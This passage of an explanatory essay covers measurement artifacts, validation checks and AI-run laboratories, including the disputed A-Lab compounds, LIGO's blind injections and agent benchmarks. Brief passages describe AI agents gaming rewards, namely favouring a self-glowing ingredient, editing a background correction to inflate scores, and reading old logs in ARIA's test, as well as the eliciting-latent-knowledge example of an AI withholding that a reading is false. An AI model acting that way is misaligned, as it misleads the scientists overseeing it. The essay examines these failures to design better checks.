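Astronomers have an advantage here because they often observe one star with many instruments and many stars with one instrument. Audenaert and colleagues used this to build training examples, each containing three *light curves*, records of a star's brightness over time. The second shows the same star as the first through a different instrument configuration, and the third shows a different star through the same configuration as the first.

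Two networks process every light curve. Training rewards the *physics encoder* for giving the first and second light curves similar encodings, so it has to capture properties of the star. It rewards the *instrument encoder* for doing the same with the first and third. A third network learns to rebuild the original light curve from both encodings, which stops the encoders from discarding too much.

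The team tested this on 40,000 simulated light curves of 2,000 stars in 17 configurations. A small program then predicted one property of each star from the physics encoding. It did as well as or better than a program using an ordinary single encoding, while using a tenth as many labelled examples. The separation was incomplete, since the instrument encoding still carried some information about the star. The simulation was also favourable because each configuration's distortions were random and centred on zero, so the 17 shared no large fault.

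*Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real images of about 100,000 galaxies that two surveys both photographed. The Legacy Surveys cover more of the sky, while the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey (HSC) takes sharper images of fainter objects. During training, the researchers hide one image, such as the HSC image of one galaxy, and have the system generate it. The physics encoder receives the Legacy image of the same galaxy. The instrument encoder receives HSC images of up to five other galaxies close to it in the sky, which HSC observed under similar conditions.

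The researchers then measured how well a small network could predict known quantities from each encoding. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. They compared the results with AION-1, a large astronomy model that makes no attempt to separate the two, and with an untrained network:

| Quantity | Physics encoding | Instrument encoding | AION-1 | Untrained network |
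|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy's shape | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Galaxy's redshift, a guide to its distance | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| How faint a galaxy the Legacy image can show | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Number of Legacy exposures | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur in the HSC image | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Dust in the Milky Way | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The physics encoding contains little information about the survey, and the instrument encoding contains much more. The instrument encoding still predicts redshift fairly well, but so does an untrained network, so the redshift information was present before training, and training failed to remove it.

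The separation matters in practice for an AI that searches for new phenomena. The team's list of the twelve most unusual galaxies according to AION-1 included saturated pixels, coloured bands and noisy images. The list according to the physics encoding included merging and distorted galaxies and no obvious artifacts.

These scores measure what information an encoding contains, but not whether a model uses it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied how AION-1 predicts redshift. They did not look for instrument effects, but they found that such scores can be a poor guide to what the model uses. One component's output was the best in its layer for predicting how spread out a galaxy is, with an R² of 0.77, yet switching it off changed redshift accuracy by less than 0.002. Another component's output predicted a galaxy's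 dust poorly, with an R² of 0.26, but switching it off lowered the redshift score from 0.93 to 0.88, with the largest drop for dusty galaxies. So AION-1 may contain information about a survey's exposures without relying on it, and a low score does not prove that a model ignores the instrument.

### Can models clean their own data?

Results from the galaxy system partly support the optimistic view that a large enough model can learn what each instrument adds to the data and subtract it, without separate correction. Given an HSC image with a severe artifact, the system produced a version without the artifact that kept the galaxy's shape. A separate network that measures galaxy shapes in HSC images did almost as well on images the system had generated from Legacy data (R² of 0.81) as on real ones (0.82). Training on only 1,000 matched galaxies gave 81% of the improvement in predicting physical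 properties that the full set gave.

But the models learned which features came from the instrument with help from people, who arranged for several instruments to observe the same object and recorded which instrument took each image. When Mercader-Perez and colleagues gave the instrument encoder random galaxies instead of neighbouring ones, its score for predicting how faint a galaxy the Legacy image can show fell from 0.68 to 0.20. An archive in which each hospital scans its own patients on its own machine has no images of the same patient from different machines.

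The training signal also sorts features by which images share them, not by where they come from. Dust in the Milky Way, for example, makes the galaxies behind it look dimmer and redder. The dust is part of the sky, not the instrument, but the system put most of the information about it in the instrument encoding because neighbouring galaxies lie behind much the same dust. An astronomer who discarded that encoding as contamination would also lose most of the information about the dust.

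Training a model to discard more information about the instrument can also make it discard more information about the world. Mercader-Perez and colleagues trained the same encoders with an objective like Audenaert and colleagues', which directly rewards similar encodings. The resulting physics encoding contained almost nothing about the survey's depth, but it was worse at predicting six of seven galaxy properties. This is probably because the objective keeps only what both surveys can show, and so loses detail visible only in the sharper HSC images.

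SPECTRA may have the same drawback. After the extra training, scores on one cancer classification test fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The test used images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection in which each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the site can name the cancer without examining the cells. The researchers could not tell whether the models had stopped using this shortcut or had lost useful biological information. SPECTRA also compares stains on neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so it may teach a model to ignore some real differences.

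As in any comparison between instruments, the most serious limit is a fault they all share. If both galaxy surveys used a program that makes faint galaxies look rounder than they are, the physics encoder would learn the false roundness as a property of the galaxy. Mercader-Perez and colleagues state that their method assumes artifacts are only weakly correlated across instruments. The same limit applies to SPECTRA, whose slides all came from one institution. An error in how that institution prepares tissue would appear in all 91 versions of each spot, and the training would preserve it.

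### Why random test sets hide the problem

Sometimes people want a model to learn the instrument's behaviour. *SensOFormer* (Rautela and Scheinker, 2026) trains a model on sensor records from several particle accelerators, machines with thousands of interacting parts. The model learns by filling in readings that the researchers have hidden, and engineers can adapt it to recognise a failing component. It would be useless for that task if it ignored how the machine itself behaves.

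The usual test on held-out data can mislead when developers pick those data at random. Rautela and Scheinker split 10,000 recordings from a high-voltage power system into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. All 11 models they compared, including nine earlier ones, got perfect scores. They then ran 21 tests that imitate the early stages of a fault, when a warning would be useful. The nine earlier models passed between 5 and 20 of these tests, while one of the other two, the larger version of SensOFormer, passed all 21.

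When the test data were recorded can matter as much as the choice of test. When the same model filled in hidden readings from one accelerator, its average error was 1.7 on held-out data from the years it had trained on and 6.7 on data from the following year. Part of that increase may come from a different mix of sensors, since the error is in each sensor's own units.

Random splitting fails because it puts images from each instrument in both the training and test sets. In the example of the two tissue scanners, 90% of scanner A's test images would contain cancer, just like its training images, so the model that looks for pink would still score 90%. Zech and colleagues kept all of each NIH and Mount Sinai patient's images in the same set, and their model still scored 0.931.

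Developers can instead split the data by instrument. With four scanners, they train on three, test on the fourth and repeat this until each scanner has been the test. A shortcut that depends on recognising a known scanner then doesn't help, because the test scanner is new to the model. Developers can also score a program that receives only the name of the instrument, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. If that program scores 0.861, a model's score of 0.931 on the same data is much less impressive.

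Splitting the data by instrument shows how little evidence there often is about performance on a new one. A test on 100,000 images from four scanners measures performance on those four well, but for predicting performance on a fifth, it is closer to four trials than to 100,000. The held-out instruments also must not influence any earlier decision about the model. If developers try ten versions and keep the one that does best on the held-out scanner, they have in effect used that scanner for training.

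A model that relies on a shortcut found everywhere will pass this test too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that the tube often appears in X-rays labelled as showing the condition. A model could learn to detect the tube, score well at every hospital that uses the same treatment, and miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet. To find this flaw, someone would have to know about the tubes and test the model on X-rays taken before treatment.

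## What goes wrong when an AI runs and judges its own experiments?

An autonomous laboratory can check a result with another experiment, which should help it avoid the kind of shortcut that misled the pneumonia models. But software in these laboratories usually also decides whether an experiment worked, and a wrong decision affects both what the laboratory reports and which experiment it runs next. The best-documented case comes from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

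### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 the A-Lab's team announced in *Nature* that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. One of the authors was Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who later co-founded Periodic Labs. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the laboratory worked:

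1. The team chose targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. It kept compounds that should be stable and were missing from the main database of known inorganic structures, the ICSD.
2. Models that had learned from 24,304 publications proposed up to five recipes for each target, and a temperature.
3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.
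4. Software identified the crystals in the product and estimated how much of each there was. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the laboratory moved on. Otherwise a planning program used the result to choose another recipe.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in this way, about six per target. The software in the last step decided which recipes had succeeded, when to stop and what to try next. It also kept a list of which substances had reacted with each other. The planning program used this list to skip recipes that seemed bound to reach a known dead end, which could cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. If the software misidentified a substance, the error could therefore also cause the planning program to skip an experiment that would have exposed it.

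### How does X-ray diffraction identify a powder?

Each layer of atoms in a crystal reflects a little of an X-ray beam. The reflections from successive layers reinforce each other only at angles where the extra distance travelled is a whole number of wavelengths. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the first such angle θ satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

Instruments usually plot the result against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. The A-Lab's X-rays have a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, so layers 0.42 nanometres apart give a peak at about 21 degrees. A powder contains tiny crystals facing every way, so one scan picks up the peaks from all the layers. The positions of the peaks give the spacings between layers, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms the layers contain, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

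To identify the compounds in a scanned sample, software has to start with a list of candidate structures and calculate the pattern each would give. It then adjusts their amounts, their exact dimensions, the shape of the peaks and the background until the combined pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this *Rietveld refinement*. A close match shows that the chosen candidates can explain the pattern, but another set might explain it just as well, and the software can't identify a compound that is missing from its list.

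At the A-Lab, a neural network proposed the candidates and a second program did the fitting. The network had learned from simulated patterns, including patterns the team had calculated from theory for the target. The software estimated the network's confidence by running 100 versions of it, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and counting how many agreed. But all 100 versions had learned from the same simulated patterns, so a gap in those patterns could cause errors in all of them.

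### Errors in 35 of 36 successes

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the paper soon after it came out, and joined forces with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 compounds: the original 41, and two that the A-Lab's team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In seven of these, by the laboratory's own estimate, the target made up less than half of the powder. That left 36 full successes, and the critics found at least one kind of error in 35 of them:

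| Error | Number of the 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too badly to support a conclusion | 18 | A barium zirconium tin oxide, Ba2ZrSnO6 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 | A magnesium nickel oxide, Mg3NiO4 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and chemists already knew a version without it | 24 | A lead antimony tin oxide, Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 |
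| The compound was already in the database | 3 | A magnesium titanium phosphate, reported in 1993 |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many samples had several errors. For Ba2ZrSnO6, the A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. The critics explained all the obvious peaks with two leftover starting materials and two known compounds, which suggests the reaction had not finished. They argued that a laboratory looking for new materials has to test whether known materials could explain its data, not just the predicted one.

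Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's fitting was at "completely novice human level". But the critics had worse data than the laboratory, because they recovered the diffraction patterns by tracing the published graphs with software. They did not claim their own fits were definitive.

### Two structures with one pattern

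The most common error comes from how theorists calculate crystals. A standard calculation needs a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project contains only *ordered* structures. Many real oxides are *disordered*, meaning that two metals share the same positions at random. An ordered structure can therefore be missing from the database of known compounds even though chemists have known its disordered version for decades.

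Diffraction can sometimes distinguish an ordered crystal from one whose metals are mixed at random. In the ordered Mg3NiO4 that the Materials Project predicted, layers that are half nickel alternate with layers of pure magnesium. Layers of the same kind are 0.42 nanometres apart, with a layer of the other kind halfway between. At 21 degrees, reflections from the halfway layers are half a wavelength out of step with the rest, so they would all cancel if every layer contained the same mixture. But nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the half-nickel layers reflect more strongly and the ordered crystal produces a peak. The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak. Its sample had the intended proportions of nickel and magnesium, judging by the size of the crystal's repeating unit, but the metals were mixed at random, as in a series of magnesium nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years.

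The lead compound is harder to identify because X-rays hardly distinguish tin from antimony, whose ions each have 46 electrons in these oxides. The predicted structure puts the two metals in separate positions, while a known compound has them mixed. Leeman and colleagues calculated the X-ray patterns of both structures and found them almost identical, since the extra peaks that ordering adds are very weak. Repeating the A-Lab's scan a thousand times would measure the pattern more precisely, but both structures would still fit it. The arrangement of the metals was therefore not identifiable, in the sense of the earlier algebra, from the data the laboratory collected.

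The critics fitted the pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide, and argued that there is no reason to announce a new material when a known one explains the data. This rule is sensible, but a good fit with the known compound doesn't prove that the ordered one was absent. The A-Lab had reported five compounds of this family, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

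### What did the correction settle?

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data. He accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, they say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then fitted all the patterns again by hand, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the results. The team upheld 36 of the 40 identifications and judged the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain the same patterns.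 Leeman and colleagues also counted 36 compounds as full successes, but their list included the zinc compound.

The correction ended the dispute over novelty, largely in the critics' favour. It also removed part of the dispute over identification, because the corrected paper counts a sample as a success if it contains either the ordered target or a disordered version of it. The A-Lab can therefore count a powder as a success even if its critics consider it a known material.

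The team and its critics still disagree about the badly fitted patterns. The team says that in each of its 36 cases the pattern fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. The critics thought that half of the samples they examined gave no reliable evidence of their contents. Even a good fit may not identify the compound. The critics pointed out that the pattern of a predicted calcium nickel phosphate is almost the same as that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium. Measuring which elements a sample contains would help, and chemical societies require this for a new compound. But in a mixture it gives only the average composition and cannot show which crystals contain the calcium. Someone would have to make purer samples to settle the matter.

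The robots correctly followed the software's instructions for mixing and heating. The problem arose when software turned a reading into a claim and people published that claim.

### More hypotheses and more people

The same group later wrote *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), software that looks for several explanations of a pattern. They acknowledge that several combinations of compounds can fit one pattern and that diffraction alone sometimes cannot distinguish between them. Dara starts with single candidates, adds others one at a time, and drops a branch when another compound no longer improves the fit by much. It then reports every combination that fits well, not only the best. For one mixture of chromium and manganese oxides, it found two related compounds whose dimensions differ by about 0.5%. The sample's dimensions fell between theirs, which suggested an intermediate composition.

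Fei and colleagues first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders, which they had weighed out themselves so that they knew the right answers. Using eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20, and a widely used commercial program identified 18. The products of real reactions were harder. Across 20 products from the A-Lab, a human expert could account for every peak in 16, Dara in 15 and the commercial program in 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the two results were not fully independent, and accounting for every peak does not guarantee that the compounds are right. Still, Dara was a large improvement on the commercial program, which returns only one answer.

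The A-Lab's newer dataset also relies more on people. For *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory heated every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 in all. The dataset includes pairs that did not react, and it keeps the raw scans so others can repeat the analysis. Two experts separately scored how well the identified compounds explained each of the 1,351 scans, and a third decided when they disagreed. This scoring required at least 2,702 judgements, or about 225 hours at five minutes each. If an expert rejected the software's answer, a person did the fit by hand.

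*Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) already uses these reactions to try to predict the temperature at which two solids start to react. A model trained on the dataset will learn from human judgement as well as from instrument readings. The scores rate how well a structure fits the pattern, so when two structures fit equally well, the wrong one can get the top score. According to Scientific American, Ceder's laboratory runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so expert review of every scan will get harder to sustain.

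### The same mistake without a robot

Chemists can make this kind of mistake without a robot. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, proposed a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr2O6. Its developers had the compound made, found that the two metals shared positions at random, and presented it as a new material. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the sample had the same structure as an oxide first reported in 1971, which was in the reference data the developers had used to check for novelty. The two descriptions gave different coordinates for the oxygen atoms, but they match when one crystal is rotated by 90 degrees.

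Juelsholt also got a different composition from the same scan. The developers reported one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while Juelsholt's fit gave 43 for every 57. The developers' fit implied that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible. Vibration and the proportion of heavy atoms both affect the heights of the peaks, so a wrong value for one distorts the other. Juelsholt says the new ratio may also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument in enough detail, and suggests measuring the sample again.

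The composition that MatterGen proposed was new only in the narrow sense that no one had reported those exact proportions. Chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, and it is easy to pick an unreported one within that range.

### Why the best reading is usually too good

The A-Lab's errors mostly came from explanations missing from the list. Even if its software made no such mistakes, an automated laboratory would have another problem, because it runs many experiments and keeps the ones that look best.

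The simplest problem arises when a laboratory keeps trying recipes until its software reports success, as the A-Lab did with each target. Suppose the software wrongly reports the target in 5% of samples that do not contain it. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in six failed recipes is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A laboratory that tried six recipes for each of 58 compounds that cannot exist would then report making about 15 of them.

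Now suppose that a laboratory makes 1,000 candidates and wants to find the strongest. Their true strengths average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and each reading has a random error with the same standard deviation. The variances add, so the readings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reading averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

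Half of the variation in the readings comes from real differences and half from error. On average, then, a candidate's true strength is half its reading, and the winner's is about 2.3. The error isn't biased, since across all 1,000 candidates it averages zero. The laboratory creates the bias by choosing, because a candidate is more likely to come top if its error happens to be large and positive. The overstatement grows with the size of the search:

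| Candidates | Best reading, on average | True value of that candidate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The search is still worthwhile, because a candidate at 2.3 is far better than a typical one. This part of the problem is easy to fix by measuring the winner again, since the second reading will, on average, give the correct value of 2.3.

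Artifacts are worse. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 samples carry an artifact that adds 10 to the reading. Those ten will read about 10, give or take 1.4, while the best of the other 990 reads about 4.6, so the top ten will almost always be the ten artifacts. Their true strengths average zero, so the laboratory would have done as well by picking ten samples at random. Measuring them again on the same instrument would not help, because the artifact would come back. A fault that affects 1% of a dataset can fill the list of discoveries while barely changing the dataset's average.

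How much this matters depends on how common real successes are. Suppose a test detects every molecule that binds to a protein but also gives a false positive for 2% of those that don't. If one molecule in 1,000 binds, testing 1,000 will produce about 20 false positives and one true positive. If 22 in every 100 bind, testing 100 will produce 22 true positives and fewer than two false ones. A rate of 22% is the lower end of the success rate in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, which describes proteins that Claude models designed to bind to 15 targets. An AI's positive results are therefore more trustworthy when it is good at designing candidates than when it is searching for something very rare.

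Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unlike an X-ray scan, the check has no measurement error, so a proof that passes on the millionth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first. AlphaProof could therefore train on enormous numbers of attempts without rewarding wrong proofs that passed by luck. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express what the mathematician meant, which a person can check by reading it.

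### When the reading is also the reward

Lila advertises a platform on which every hypothesis "gets graded by reality", but in practice the grade is a score that software computes from an instrument's reading. Suppose a laboratory judges how much protein a mixture has made by how brightly it glows, and one ingredient in a hundred glows by itself. An agent rewarded for brightness will soon favour that ingredient and propose more mixtures containing it after each round of training, so an artifact that began in 1% of the samples could end up in most of them. If a model were instead trained once on a fixed archive of such samples, the artifact would stay at 1% of its data.

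Cubuk's remark that measured properties are "hard to hack" is true in the sense that flattery does not affect lab equipment. But an agent can still exploit a fault without planning to, by trying many things and repeating what scores well.

A more capable system might work out that the reading is wrong and still gain nothing by reporting it. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its example was an AI that guards a diamond and learns to predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may infer that the diamond is gone, but its training rewards it only for predicting a picture of a diamond.

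### What happened when agents ran biology experiments?

An agent at Google nearly made this kind of mistake in 2026. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a system that designs molecules meant to bind to disease targets, has a liquid-handling robot test them and uses the results to plan the next round. Its software tracks the position of the robot's arm, the volume in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and checks each instruction for problems such as a collision before the robot acts.

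*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes one search for molecules that bind to the muscle protein myoglobin. The system seemed to have found a better one, but a control showed that the molecule did not bind specifically to myoglobin. A molecule that sticks to almost anything can produce a strong signal, and only a comparison shows whether it prefers its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the control, it would have based that round on the false lead. Google's researchers still review the designs and supervise the robot.

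This counts in favour of systems that run experiments, since the agent could get the missing comparison. The collision checks could not have caught the problem, because the robot had carried out the experiment correctly.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks also checked designs before their robots ran them. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5 wrote each experiment as a digital file, and a program tested whether the design was scientifically sound and whether the equipment could carry it out. The file format is one of the places where people's assumptions enter the process. The check keeps out impossible experiments but cannot show whether a surprisingly good result is real. The search was also large enough that picking the best readings would noticeably overstate them, unless the laboratory measured those designs again. The team acknowledged that its own costs are not directly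 comparable with the list price of a commercial kit, which makes protein at around $800,000 per gram.

Agents have also begun to write the lab notebooks that people would use to check their work. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls first seeing a notebook entry written by a model. If the same model designs an experiment, interprets it and writes it up, its notebook will probably repeat any mistake in the interpretation.

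The laboratory company Adaptyv Bio tested proteins designed by several versions of Claude, taking duplicate measurements at five concentrations. The models therefore did not judge their own designs. Because the laboratory did not know which model had made each design, its expectations about a model could not affect how it treated that model's designs.

### A test with known answers

It is hard to find out how often an agent draws the wrong conclusion from a real experiment, because nobody has an answer key. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, avoided this problem by testing agents in virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five rules that do not hold on Earth, so a model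 could not recall them from its training data. An agent had up to 24 hours to discover the rules using three to six simulated instruments.

The best results were uneven. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. These results are good evidence that models trained mainly on text can discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, which some sceptics had doubted.

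ARIA's results are less informative about reliability, because its scoring did not penalise wrong rules. An agent that submitted five correct rules and five false ones would have scored the same as one that submitted only the five correct ones. ARIA also introduced selection by running each model three times in each world and keeping the best run. If a model had a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, it would find two on average, but the best of three runs would average 2.9. The instruments were simulations in worlds that ARIA describes as completely observable, so the agents did not have to cope with a loose cable or a contaminated sample.

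The result most relevant to a real laboratory came from a mistake in the set-up. In early runs, where the agents could see old logs or shared folders, they sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA describes this as reasonable, since old logs are evidence, but removed the access because it spoiled the test. An agent with access to a laboratory's analysis code or calibration files would have a similar opportunity. If changing a background correction raised the measured strength of every alloy by 5%, an agent rewarded for strength could learn to change the correction without making a better alloy.

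## Which checks would automated science need?

An agent that earns a reward for strong alloys and can edit its own background correction needs checks it does not control. Scientists already have many such checks, and eight of them cover most of the faults in the earlier cases. Each adds information that the ordinary readings lack, which exposes some faults but not others.

### Known inputs

The basic check is to calibrate instruments against a known input on a schedule. Laboratories buy *reference materials*, batches of a substance whose properties a standards body has certified. Hospitals scan *phantoms*, objects of known shape and density that stand in for a patient.

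The schedule for measuring references matters most where software acts on each result. Martland (2026) reports in *The design challenge of instrument reliability in automated labs* that laboratory planners consider drift a bigger risk than failure in an automated sequence. Unlike a failed instrument, which stops the work, a drifting one keeps producing plausible data. If a laboratory measures its reference every 50 runs and the reference reads wrong, up to 50 results are in doubt, along with every experiment the software chose because of them.

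Small drifts take many reference readings to detect. Suppose the random error of one reading has a standard deviation of 1 and the instrument has drifted by 0.5. One reference reading can't show that drift, but the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.25, so the drift would be twice the standard error. If a laboratory uses a tenth of its instrument time for reference readings, it needs 160 runs to collect those 16.

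A reference material can also behave differently from the sample. Chemists deal with this by *spiking* the sample with a known amount of the substance they want to measure. Suppose an instrument reads 30 micrograms of lead per litre in river water, and only 40 after a chemist adds 20 more. The instrument has registered half of the added lead, probably because something in the water suppresses the signal, so the true figure was nearer 60. This correction assumes that the added lead behaves like the lead already there. Spiking also misses a constant offset, because an instrument that reads 10 for pure water would still show the full rise of 20.

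### Runs where nothing should happen

Measuring pure water would expose that offset. This is a negative control, a run in which the effect is absent. A *null test* applies the analysis to data that cannot contain the effect, as Heymann did when he aligned images of pure noise. These tests catch contamination, background signals and procedures that produce the effect themselves. They miss any fault that loses real signals, because a detector that records nothing would pass every negative control.

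A few clean controls are weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If software wrongly reports a target in 5% of the samples that lack it, 20 blank samples will all come out clean 36% of the time. It takes about 60 clean blanks to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. A search in which one candidate in a thousand is real needs the 3,000. A robot can run that many blanks more easily than a graduate student can, but they still take the place of 3,000 other experiments.

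### Hidden test signals

Whoever runs a reference sample usually knows that it is one. A test signal hidden from the people or software that interpret the readings also checks their judgement. LIGO ran the best-known test of this kind five years before its detectors recorded a real gravitational wave.

Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that an actuator can push LIGO's mirrors in the pattern a gravitational wave would produce, and the control system then responds as it would to a real wave. LIGO normally records such tests openly. For the run that ended in October 2010, which it shared with the Virgo detector in Italy, the analysts agreed to let a few colleagues secretly decide whether to add signals and seal the details in an envelope.

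On 16 September 2010 both LIGO detectors recorded a short signal of rising frequency, like the one two merging stars or black holes would emit. Scientists on duty noticed it almost at once and asked telescope operators to search for a flash of light. The source seemed to lie towards the constellation Canis Major, so they called the event the Big Dog.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the team's estimate of how often chance would produce a match as strong as the one they had found. Like Weber, they shifted one detector's record in time against the other's. A hundred shifts produced no match as strong, which showed only that chance would produce one less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds. This simulated about 200,000 years of observation and gave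 five matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. Because the search had covered six categories of event, any of which could have produced a false alarm, they divided by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

The team also looked for another cause. Seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers at the sites recorded nothing that could explain the event. One detector had produced a loud glitch nine seconds earlier, but the signal lasted less than four seconds, and studies that included removing the glitch from the data found no connection.

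The collaborations wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and learned that the Big Dog signal was fake. According to LIGO's account, the analysts had also got some details wrong. The secret team had injected the signal of a neutron star merging with a black hole, in a different part of the sky from the one the analysts had identified. The injection software had two bugs, an outdated model of the wave and a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right answers.

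The exercise showed that the system could find a signal of an expected kind and that hundreds of people could agree on what it was. It did not test a signal of an unexpected shape. It also showed that a search for instrumental causes can miss a real one, since an actuator had pushed the mirrors and nobody found evidence of it. Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"*, explains that traces of an injection stay among the roughly 200,000 channels of data that each instrument saves, but that analysts follow an honour code not to look for them.

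An earlier test had exposed a fault in the procedure. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that a filter rejected an injected signal because of seismic noise at one site. The authors thought they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway and ruled out the seismic noise as its cause. Still, the filter would have rejected a real wave, and no negative control could have revealed that.

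Katsavounidis warns that these exercises take time, delay publications, and can make analysts less keen to search because a signal might be fake. Some people took the first real wave for another test, which LIGO calls natural because fakes had appeared regularly and real signals never had. A set of LIGO slides (2017) describes the same uncertainty as a benefit, since it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their own belief.

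AI developers can use hidden signals to test an agent many times. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents built analysis programs using public data from a simulated particle detector. The researchers then froze each program and ran it on 10 to 40 sealed datasets with different hidden answers and slightly altered detector behaviour. An agent that merely remembers that the Higgs boson's mass is 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV. Across four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the score of the experts' analyses, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. On one task, six of Gemini's sessions beat the experts.

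The agents often stated uncertainties as small as the experts', but theirs were less often accurate and far more often too small. A laboratory that trusted an agent's error bars would therefore be overconfident, and an evaluator can measure by how much by hiding known signals in the data. Knowing the answers also lets the evaluator detect bias by averaging over more datasets. If the uncertainty on each of 40 datasets is 1, the uncertainty on their average is 0.16, so a shared bias of 0.5 becomes obvious. But the sealed datasets all came from simulations of one experiment, so an analysis could pass this check and still fail on a fault that the simulation leaves out.

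### Hiding the answer

People tend to look harder for mistakes in a result they don't like, so in a *blind analysis* they settle every choice before they see the result. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) shows how small biases can add up to a false signal. Suppose 2,500 collisions contain no signal, and ten selection rules each keep 90% of them. About 872 should survive. If the analyst tunes the rules while watching the result, and each keeps 90.9% instead, about 963 survive. The surplus of 91 is about three times the usual random variation of 30, which looks like the first evidence of a discovery.

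Physicists hide the answer from themselves in several ways. In 1932 Frank Dunnington asked his machinist to build an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees into his apparatus, and did not learn the true angle until he had finished everything else. The KTeV collaboration, which studied particles called kaons, had a program add a secret random number to its result and removed the number a week before announcing the measurement. Teams that search for rare events often do not look at the region where the signal would appear until they have fixed their selection rules.

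Klein and Roodman warn that a team can miss something large and unexpected if it avoids looking at its data, so they recommend hiding as little of the data as possible. They also say blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", the analyst's own bias. For example, the OPERA team hid its result from itself, but a loose cable still distorted its neutrino measurement.

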